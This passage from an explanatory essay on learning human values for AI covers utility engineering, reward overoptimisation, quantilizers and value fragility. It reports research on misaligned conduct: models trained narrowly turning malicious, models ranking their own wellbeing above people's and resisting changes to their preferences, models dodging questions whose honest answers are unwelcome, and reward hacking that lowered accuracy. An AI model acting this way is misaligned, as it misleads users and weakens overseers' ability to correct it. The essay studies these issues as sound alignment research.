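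One critic of Barnett remarked that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. The answers would by definition be as good as a human's, but nobody thinks this program would make a superintelligence safe. Defenders replied that a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own reasoning and evaluate every step of every plan. The critics asked how, concretely, this would help. One suggestion was to make a system reason in text that people can read.

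Speed and context are advantages, but they don't make the judgements more accurate. The limit on what an AI can lose by maximising a learned function holds only if the function is accurate on *every* history. Barnett's standard, "about as good as a human", describes performance on typical questions. A model could meet that standard and still badly overrate a few strange outcomes, and an AI that optimises hard for the score is likely to find them. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement. That level is enough for an adviser whom people can overrule, but not for a function that an AI maximises without further checks.

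### Getting an AI to act on it

Yudkowsky's main reply to Barnett was that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, because observations can correct a wrong prediction but nothing similar corrects a wrong preference. He argued that the complexity of human wishes makes this harder, since training might give an AI a very simple goal by luck but is unlikely to give it a complicated one that way.

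Another participant suggested that the relevant measure is the goal's complexity *given* what the AI already knows. Let *V* be human values and *W* the AI's model of the world. The Kolmogorov complexity *K(V)* may be enormous while *K(V | W)*, the length of the shortest program that produces *V* given *W* as input, is small. If *W* already contains a concept of what people value, the program only has to identify that concept.

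This is a good answer to the argument from complexity, but a short program can also point to the wrong thing. What people value, what they approve of and what they write about their values are similar concepts, and a training process may not distinguish between them. The exact opposite of human values is even more worrying, because specifying it takes only a few extra symbols. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had trained narrowly to write insecure code also became malicious in unrelated conversations. One interpretation is that the training preserved the models' concept of good behaviour but made them act against it.

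Some participants questioned whether anyone could know that a model only *predicts* human preferences and doesn't share them. One of them thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is making powerful AIs care *robustly*. Such an AI would have to apply its values correctly in new situations, have no competing aims and keep its values under much heavier optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if models could resist adversarial prompts without extra filters.

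Adversarial prompts are inputs designed to make a model act against the values it normally displays. Critics argue that if text alone can do this, the model has not internalised those values. Defenders reply that describing values is different from holding them. A person could accurately describe the morals of a sect she rejects, and someone else could follow her description. Separate safeguards could also stop a model that misbehaves, so the model doesn't have to resist every adversarial prompt by itself.

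The defenders are right that a corruptible model may still contain a good description of human values. But if the utility function is a language model that scores descriptions of plans, its scores must be reliable whatever those descriptions contain. An AI searching for a high score may produce hostile text that changes how the model scores plans, so a model vulnerable to such text is poorly suited to evaluating that AI's plans.

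Yudkowsky would not use a model's picture of human moral discussion to guide a superintelligence in any case. He would rather give it values such as *corrigibility* (a willingness to let people correct it) or having little impact on the world. He thought the training data lacked these values because humans don't have them. Another participant replied that people do discuss them, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of "make sure you keep doing what these people say". If so, a language model's grasp of concepts may be just as useful for specifying a more modest goal.

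### Utility engineering

Barnett's proposal would use a model's knowledge of human values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models have coherent preferences of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and tested 23 language models. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders because models often favour an option for its position.

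They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

For example, if *x* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and *y* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about. It focused on outcomes that had similar estimated utilities or that it had rarely compared.

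If a model has no coherent preferences, no set of utilities will fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with capability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Someone choosing at random would form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all triples. The largest models did so in less than 1%. The table gives several of the correlations.

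| What they measured | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| How badly the utility function fits the choices | −0.77 |
| How confidently the model chooses | 0.80 |
| How often preferences form a cycle (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Gap between the utility of a gamble and the average utility of its outcomes | −0.91 |
| How often open-ended answers name the option with the highest utility | 0.87 |
| Acceptance of future changes to its own preferences | −0.64 |

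The open-ended questions included which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. A simple readout of a large model's internal activity also predicted its utilities, but for small models the readout did little better than chance.

Hardly anyone would endorse some of the values these utilities imply. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve *U(N) = a* ln *N + b* to the utility of saving *N* people from each country. If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* differs by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, then one life in the favoured country is worth ten in the other. They found roughly this rate for GPT-4o between Japan and the United States. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Its choices between money now and more money later fitted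 a hyperbolic discount curve, the same pattern that led Alice to put off her paper. A model that learns from human text may therefore acquire people's biases along with their values.

Different models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the right values.

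### The simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with better ones. They simulated a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group of people discusses a question and then votes, and used the votes as their target. For each question, they drew ten profiles from United States census data and had the model Llama-3.3-70B play the citizens. A randomly chosen citizen spoke in each of two turns, and then all ten reasoned about the question and voted. If seven voted for A, the target probability of choosing A was 70%.

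They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce these probabilities on 12,745 questions, and tested it on another 3,187. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 41.7% of the test questions before training, worse than tossing a coin, and on 79.6% afterwards. Its political preferences also became visibly less one-sided.

The experiment shows that training can change a model's expressed preferences and that the change carries over to new comparisons. It provides much weaker evidence that the new preferences are what people want. The votes came from another language model imitating citizens, after almost no discussion. The training and test questions also compared outcomes from the same list of 373. A real citizens' assembly could supply a better target, but it couldn't answer nearly 16,000 questions, so a model would still have to generalise from the assembly's answers.

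### Changes of wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the preferences depended on how they asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each model's utilities remained highly correlated across these variations.

Critics found that other changes mattered more. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test with the same comparisons between lives in different countries, but GPT-4o could answer on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant "no preference". GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison. The unequal preferences came back on a four-point scale with no midpoint.

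The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because its training may have taught it to answer sensitive questions safely. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny such preferences if asked directly. But the test does reveal a weakness of forced choices. If a model leans only slightly towards one option but chooses it every time, the Thurstonian fit treats this as a strong preference. Similarly, if someone made Ana choose between law and philosophy over and over, her choices would produce a complete ranking of careers, which would hide that she considers neither better.

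Unstable answers may also come from badly designed questions. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines an experiment on moral dilemmas whose prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", named the dilemma without describing it, and always put "Yes" before "No". Asking for advice can trigger flattery or a refusal, and naming the dilemma lets a model recite what it remembers. With better prompts, all four OpenAI models in the replication gave utilitarian answers to the trolley dilemma, and GPT-4o did so 99–100% of the time, a stability that the original prompt had obscured.

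When a model's choices change with the task, the change is harder to dismiss as a result of bad wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same kinds of choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task changed the answers far more than paraphrasing did. Broad rankings of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the order within particular subjects often changed, and the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

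The logarithmic curve explains how exchange rates can change a lot while the broad ranking stays the same. With *a* = 1, a change of only 0.9 in *b* multiplies an exchange rate by about 2.5. An AI that maximises a utility function uses these rates whenever it trades some of one good thing for more of another, so the rates need to be stable as well as the ranking.

The models may have had stable values and been predicting what a journalist or a video blogger would choose, which is a reasonable way to write a script. People also express different priorities at work and among friends. But removing the task did not reveal an underlying average in a related experiment on which countries the models favoured. All five leaned further towards richer countries without a task than they did on average across the contexts. Anyone who wants one utility function from such a model must decide which context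 to trust.

### Coherence beyond a fixed list

A utility function can fit a fixed list of outcomes and still fail on new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into "ladders" of seven versions. For example, a ladder could run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. If a model prefers the middle version to some unrelated outcome, it should prefer the better versions to that outcome at least as often.

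For each ladder, they compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes and checked whether the model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the share of comparisons in which this never happened, for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
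| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size were more coherent when given time to reason, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one. The test is deliberately strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. But failures matter in a function that an AI will maximise, because if a drug that cures most patients scores slightly higher than one that cures them all, the AI will choose the worse drug.

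*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with 20 models from ten companies. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences. For example, a model might choose between sorting 20 words and sorting 40, or between two Quora questions to answer. As in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

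The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues compared models across a wide range of ability and looked for contradictions among a fixed set of options, while Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences extended sensibly to new versions of an outcome. A more capable model can contradict itself less without extending its preferences more sensibly. Ambitious value learning depends more on the ladder test, because most of the histories that a utility function must score will not be in any fixed set of options.

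### Preferences that do not motivate

Coherent choices also don't guarantee that a model will work towards what it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about lives saved and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if their work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each task, one version of the prompt offered an outcome the model ranked highly and another offered one it ranked low.

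A panel of other language models, which could not see the promised outcomes, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than no prize. The models were capable of better work, since the panel preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of good work.

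The result isn't necessarily a defect, since perhaps a good translator should work equally hard whoever benefits. Some consequences did affect the models, which did worse work when the prize would fund something harmful. But the experiment shows that a utility function can describe a model's answers very accurately without describing what the model tries to achieve. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available, and later ones may behave differently.

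### What the laboratories do instead

The leading AI companies rely on what their models have learned about human values, but they do not turn it into a utility function. They train the models to follow written principles and to use judgement in applying them.

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human demonstrations and ratings of good answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year, Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, in which a model helps to generate its own training data by following a short list of principles in plain English. The constitution for Anthropic's model Claude is now much longer. It sets out principles for Claude's character and conduct, and relies on Claude's judgement to apply them to cases that nobody foresaw.

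*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest evidence of what they value. OpenAI removed much of its detailed advice on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in cases that instructions don't cover. It is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

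Neither document assigns numbers to possible histories of the world or tells a model to maximise a total. Training often does use numerical scores, but these rate a model's answers, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing them with the values of the model they help train. The written principles rely on what the model has already learned about words like "honesty" and "care". Barnett's observation about GPT-4 therefore matters a great deal in practice, even though the companies have not used it as he imagined.

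People can read and argue about written principles, and can revise them more easily than a function that an AI is already maximising. But the model still has to decide how much each value counts when two conflict, and its decisions may not match the principles. Wang and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ask their models to be honest. All 20 models in the study tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The pooled effect implies that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the more comfortable one about 86% of the time.

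## What happens when a learned function meets situations unlike its data?

A utility function learned from people's choices, brains or writing rests on a limited record of mostly familiar situations. An AI that maximises the function will face situations outside that record, if only because a powerful AI changes the world it acts in. Many functions may fit the record equally well but disagree about new situations, and the learner may have picked the wrong one. Even if the function is nearly right, the AI's search for a high score may lead it to the few situations where the function is badly wrong.

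### Functions that agree on the data

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes someone in a small maze who always takes the shortest path to square *x*. She may value only *x*, or she may also value square *y* a little and pass through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to *x*. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this maze, but an observer who can move the walls can tell them apart. If she goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, then she values *y*, and the distances show roughly how much.

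Amin and Singh proved that an observer with complete control over the environment can learn an agent's reward function, apart from its arbitrary zero point and unit, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states by knockout tournaments, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. Then, in every other state, it lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. It adjusts the odds of each gamble until the agent is indifferent, and those odds give the state's value. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to adjust the odds.

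Shah's learner has this kind of control through its simulated worlds. But the proof assumes that the agent chooses optimally in every environment. If Ana prefers salad but gives in to the temptation to eat cake, the procedure will give cake a precise but incorrect score.

Real observers also have much less control. Amin and Singh tested a version in which the observer could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and method gave an error of more than 5 points for at least one square, when the best square was worth 10. The observer could identify the rewards effectively by choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

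Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when two environments are enough. They assume that agents follow the maximum causal entropy model, with its bonus for acting unpredictably. Watching one such agent leaves a free number for every state, because of potential shaping. Watching a second agent with the same rewards in another environment constrains these numbers. Let *T*ⁱₐ be the table of probabilities that action *a* leads from each state to each other state in environment *i*, let γᵢ be the discount rate there, and let |*S*| be the number of states. The two agents reveal the reward function, up to a constant, if and only if

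$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

The matrix has 2|*S*| columns, one for each free number in each environment. A rank of 2|*S*| − 1 means that the observations determine all these numbers up to one harmless constant. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The two environments can even be the same place if one agent is more patient than the other and the actions differ enough in their effects.

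The condition always fails when part of the environment, like the weather on Ana's walk, changes independently of what anyone does. If her reward function gave her an extra 100 points for every sunny day, she would make the same decisions about her umbrella, so nobody could learn how much she likes sunshine from those decisions, or from watching more people in more climates.

This ignorance does no harm to an AI that only hands Ana her umbrella. Rolland and colleagues showed that it can also be harmless when learning from agents that move around a grid in the wind. The learner could not identify the rewards even after observing several agents in different wind conditions, but the rewards it inferred from four agents were enough to produce the best policy under new wind conditions. Rolland and colleagues also proved that a learned reward function is safe to use in a new environment if watching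 an agent there would reveal nothing more about the rewards.

An AI that could control the weather would need to know how much sunshine is worth, but nothing in Ana's behaviour shows this. Powerful AIs may control many things that people have never been able to influence, so this missing information is a much more serious problem for ambitious value learning than for a robot on a grid.

Learned rewards can carry over well when new situations resemble old ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes what may be the largest published use of IRL, in which Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A journey nobody has made before still uses roads much like those in the data, and drivers can ignore a route they dislike.

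### Choosing among the remaining functions

If several functions remain and nobody can collect more data, the AI still has to act. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing methods into three groups. Suppose Ana moves to a new city, and three reward functions fit everything she did in the old one.

| Way to work | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Average reward | Largest regret |
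|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Tram | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Taxi | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

"Best-case" methods pick any function that fits and treat it as the true one. They send Ana on foot or by taxi, depending on which function they pick. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest possible regret and choose the tram. "On-average" methods minimise the average regret, which amounts to maximising the average reward, and choose walking. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because best-case methods often fail in new environments, while worst-case methods can be too cautious and hard to compute.

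The average depends on how much weight each function gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed anything. They correct the weights so that every policy starts out equally likely and derive a formula for the resulting average reward function.

This removes one arbitrary choice, but treating all policies as equally likely is also an assumption about people, and it isn't obviously true. If none of the candidates accounts for something Ana cares about, their average won't either.

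### When the function leaves something out

Suppose that people care about two things, *a* and *b*, and must divide 100 units of resources between them. True utility is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. If the learned utility function includes only *a*, an AI maximising it will shift resources from *b* to *a* until *b* has none left.

| Units of *a* | Units of *b* | True utility |
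|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

If the world starts with 10 units of *a*, the AI helps at first. Utility rises to 14.1 at an even split, then falls to 10, below its starting value. Taking the last unit of *b* reduces utility the most. If true utility is instead the logarithm of *a* plus the logarithm of *b*, the loss is unbounded, because the logarithm of *b* goes to negative infinity as *b* approaches zero.

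Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general versions of both results. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, a constraint forces trade-offs between them, and the AI's utility function includes only some of them. If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. This is because, if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could increase its utility by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

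They also found the condition under which any omission eventually causes arbitrarily large harm. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. This happens, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing benefits for the resources it uses. The result holds whichever attributes the designers include and whichever algorithm the AI uses.

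One example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they measure only the first two. As the system optimizes for those two, total utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two they measure.

The model assumes all the attributes compete for resources. If raising *a* also raised *b*, leaving out *b* would do much less harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the AI can hold everything outside its utility function constant, but the AI would then need a way to protect things that nobody has told it about.

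### Measuring overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the standard measurements of what happens when an AI optimises a learned reward too hard. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, used the proxies to improve a language model's answers, and checked the results with the gold model.

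They improved the answers either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour, they used *KL divergence*, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model favours answers it would rarely have given before. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

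$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, say, the best-of-*n* score rises to 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000 answers. Bigger proxies and more data gave better results. A penalty on KL divergence was no better than stopping early.

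Random noise in the learned score can't explain the decline. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, then choosing answers with higher learned scores raises the true score, on average, by half as much as the learned score. For the true score to fall, the errors must be concentrated among the answers with the highest learned scores.

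*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model normally produces one of three answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality on the model's normal answers, so it looks very good in testing. But maximising it always produces the third answer, which lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.4.

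Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. For any given set of data that covers every possibility, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But whatever average error a designer accepts, there are realistic kinds of data for which a learned function can meet that standard and still lead to high regret. Testing a learned function's accuracy on examples like those it learned from, as is usual, is therefore not enough to show that the function is safe to maximise.

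*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward model that ranks the very best answers backwards with one that ranks the very worst backwards. Errors among the best answers do far more damage. With these errors, results may look acceptable while the language model stays close to its original behaviour, then collapse as optimisation continues.

A decline isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, since it still ranks everything correctly. Depending on the errors, optimisation can also make things steadily better or make them worse immediately.

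More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a model of 70 billion parameters as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the designers allow. If data are the limit, doubling the improvement means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Designers who want to avoid overoptimisation should let *K* grow only as fast as log *M*.

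The formula fitted the experiments closely, and Aouad and colleagues proved that in their model no other way of using the comparisons can beat it by more than a constant factor. But their model assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A learner that could use the relationships between human values might need fewer comparisons. However, the reward models in the experiments could generalise from one answer to another, and their results still followed the formula's curve.

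The problem also appears outside such artificial set-ups. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal reasoning in which training raised the learned reward while accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers looked more like a lawyer's, with more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer. In a separate test on 84 questions, accuracy fell early in training, from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 steps.

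Updating the reward during training does not necessarily fix this. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new expert scores made one simple reward model agree with the expert again, but the language model overoptimised each new version within 200 steps.

### Trying less hard

These results suggest that a roughly right function could be useful to an AI that doesn't maximise it. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this *mild optimisation*, which means designing systems that stop when they have achieved a goal pretty well. For example, an AI asked to find a cure for Parkinson's disease should perhaps rent some computers to search for drugs, but should not cover the land with robotic laboratories.

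The main example is the *quantilizer*, which starts with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a competent human might make. It ranks these plans by the learned utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

Picking this way makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. For any measure of harm that is never negative, it follows that

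$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[\text{harm}]$$

If one trusted plan in a million would cause a disaster, the chance of disaster at *q* = 0.01 is at most one in 10,000, even if the utility function gives the disastrous plans its highest scores. The designers need to know that people rarely come up with dangerous plans, but not which plans are dangerous.

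A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of at most about 4.6 from the trusted distribution. An AI limited only by the same maximum divergence could raise the chance of the one-in-a-million disaster to about 38% by concentrating nearly all the change on plans that lead to it.

The three answers in the earlier example show what a quantilizer gains and loses.

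| Fraction *q* | How the quantilizer chooses | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As the model normally answers | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | The first answer 96% of the time, otherwise the third | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | The first answer 80% of the time, otherwise the third | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | Always the third answer | 0.40 |

A moderate quantilizer does better than either the original model or a maximiser. But someone who didn't know the true qualities couldn't tell that 0.51 was a good choice and 0.02 a terrible one. *MONA* (2025) lists the difficulty of judging how good is good enough as the method's main weakness.

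The guarantee also weakens as the AI makes more decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The guarantee weakens faster if the AI quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With ten steps at *q* = 0.01, the factor of 100 applies ten times and the bound becomes useless. The AI should therefore choose whole plans rather than individual steps, but then the designers need a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is much harder to get.

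A quantilizer also can't do much better than the people whose actions it samples. At *q* = 0.01, it does about as well as someone who makes a hundred attempts and keeps one of the best. That may be enough for many purposes. But if a person would think of a certain cure for Parkinson's disease only once in a billion billion attempts, the quantilizer will almost never find it either. Shah's definition requires an AI that can safely use plans like that.

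### Extending the concept instead

Armstrong's *concept extrapolation* is meant to improve the function itself when it is applied to situations unlike its data. The method involves noticing when features that always occurred together in the data stop occurring together, working out the different ways to extend the old concept, and choosing between them deliberately.

In an old story told by Taylor and colleagues, the American army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it performed well. But all the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A better learner would have detected that its data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and prompted its users for guidance on such cases.

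A learner that used concept extrapolation would produce two classifiers that both fit every labelled photograph, one based on the tank and one based on the light. It would then search unlabelled photographs for ones on which the classifiers disagree, and a person would need to label only one of these to show which classifier is right. Until then, the AI could avoid actions that depended on the answer.

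With values, the same method might separate consent into explicit approval and freedom from manipulation. An AI with both concepts could foresee, before any harm occurred, that with a very persuasive assistant, people's explicit approval would no longer imply that they hadn't been manipulated.

New situations are difficult because they can combine a concept's features in many ways that the data don't cover. If 20 features have always been present or absent together, the data cover 2 of about a million possible combinations. The learner has to guess which of the others matter, and it can't consider a distinction that its model of the world leaves out. Taylor and colleagues also point out that existing methods for detecting ambiguity usually assume either very simple concepts or new cases that resemble the old ones. A method that is right about 95% of cases is not good enough if a single mistake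 could be disastrous.

In some cases, no extension is clearly correct. A person can say which photographs show Soviet tanks, but may have no answer when asked whether a perfect copy of Ana would be Ana. In these cases, concept extrapolation can usefully reveal that people have a decision to make, but they still have to make it themselves.

### Is value fragile?

How much this matters depends on how much value survives when a utility function is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile, so a future shaped by almost the right values could be worth almost nothing. For example, an AI that has learned everything people care about except avoiding boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

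A utility function can be *slightly wrong* in several ways. Suppose the AI in the example of *a* and *b* includes both but gives *a* twice its proper weight. It then maximises 2√*a* + √*b* by choosing 80 units of *a* and 20 of *b*. True utility is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of only 5%. If the weight is off by 10%, the loss is about a tenth of 1%. Leaving *b* out altogether reduces true utility by 29%, or by an unlimited amount in the version with logarithms. So value may be quite robust to errors in the weights and still be fragile to omissions, such as leaving out boredom.

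Small additions to a reward function can do as much harm as omissions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a reward function can lead to severe misalignment if it gives even a little reward to something that people want only as a means. Suppose Ana saves for 99 weeks and then takes a holiday worth 100 points, an average of 1 point a week. A learner that has watched her save infers a function that also gives 5 points for every week her account is full. An AI that maximises this function will never let her spend the money on a holiday, because 5 points every week adds up to more than 100 points every 100 weeks. The earlier example of the 99 days of boring work suggests that IRL may be especially prone to this mistake.

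Katja Grace has argued against the idea that value is fragile by comparing values to faces. Faces are complicated, and a picture of one with no nose is badly wrong, yet AI systems learned to produce convincing faces from examples without anyone writing down what a face is. Perhaps they can learn values just as well. People's values also differ, but few of us would call a future guided by a stranger's values worthless.

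The comparison with faces is good evidence that a machine can learn something complicated in great detail. But a face generator produces typical faces, much as a quantilizer with a large *q* picks typical plans. Searching for the image that a network scores as *most* like a face is a different task, and can produce images that no person would recognise as a face. Taylor and colleagues note that neural networks are notoriously overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The comparison with strangers is also weak, because strangers get bored and feel pain like everyone else. Their values differ from ours mostly in the weights, and the example of *a* and *b* suggests that errors there do the least harm.

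*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises the case for fragility in theorems. It considers an AI with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and gives conditions under which maximising almost any such objective leads to catastrophe once the AI is capable enough. Under the same conditions, an incompetent AI is harmless. For example, a coding agent acting at random on an energy grid's software would be unlikely to get a change accepted, let alone bring the grid down.

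Their argument is about how much information about human values the objective must contain. In a simplified version, an AI maximising a function chosen in complete ignorance of human values has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of producing an acceptable outcome. With 980 bits of information about their values, people can select one of 2⁹⁸⁰ functions. The chance that *any* of these would produce an acceptable outcome is at most one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so being 20 bits short is nearly as bad as having no information.

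Nobody knows how much information is needed in practice. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount needed is impractically large, and that their results apply to objectives learned from human feedback or from written principles. An optimist can reply that a language model's training data contain far more than a thousand bits about what people value. But only the bits that end up in the objective count, and they have to cover strange outcomes as well as ordinary ones.

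Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, even with an imperfect objective. This fits the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where moderate optimisation worked best. An AI limited in this way could be very useful, but its utility function would still not be safe to maximise everywhere.

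## Can continuing human feedback take the place of a complete function?

A utility function that fails in unfamiliar situations does less harm if people can correct it when those situations arise. Shah explains the appeal of continuing feedback with an analogy from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system on course.

### Driving with and without sensors

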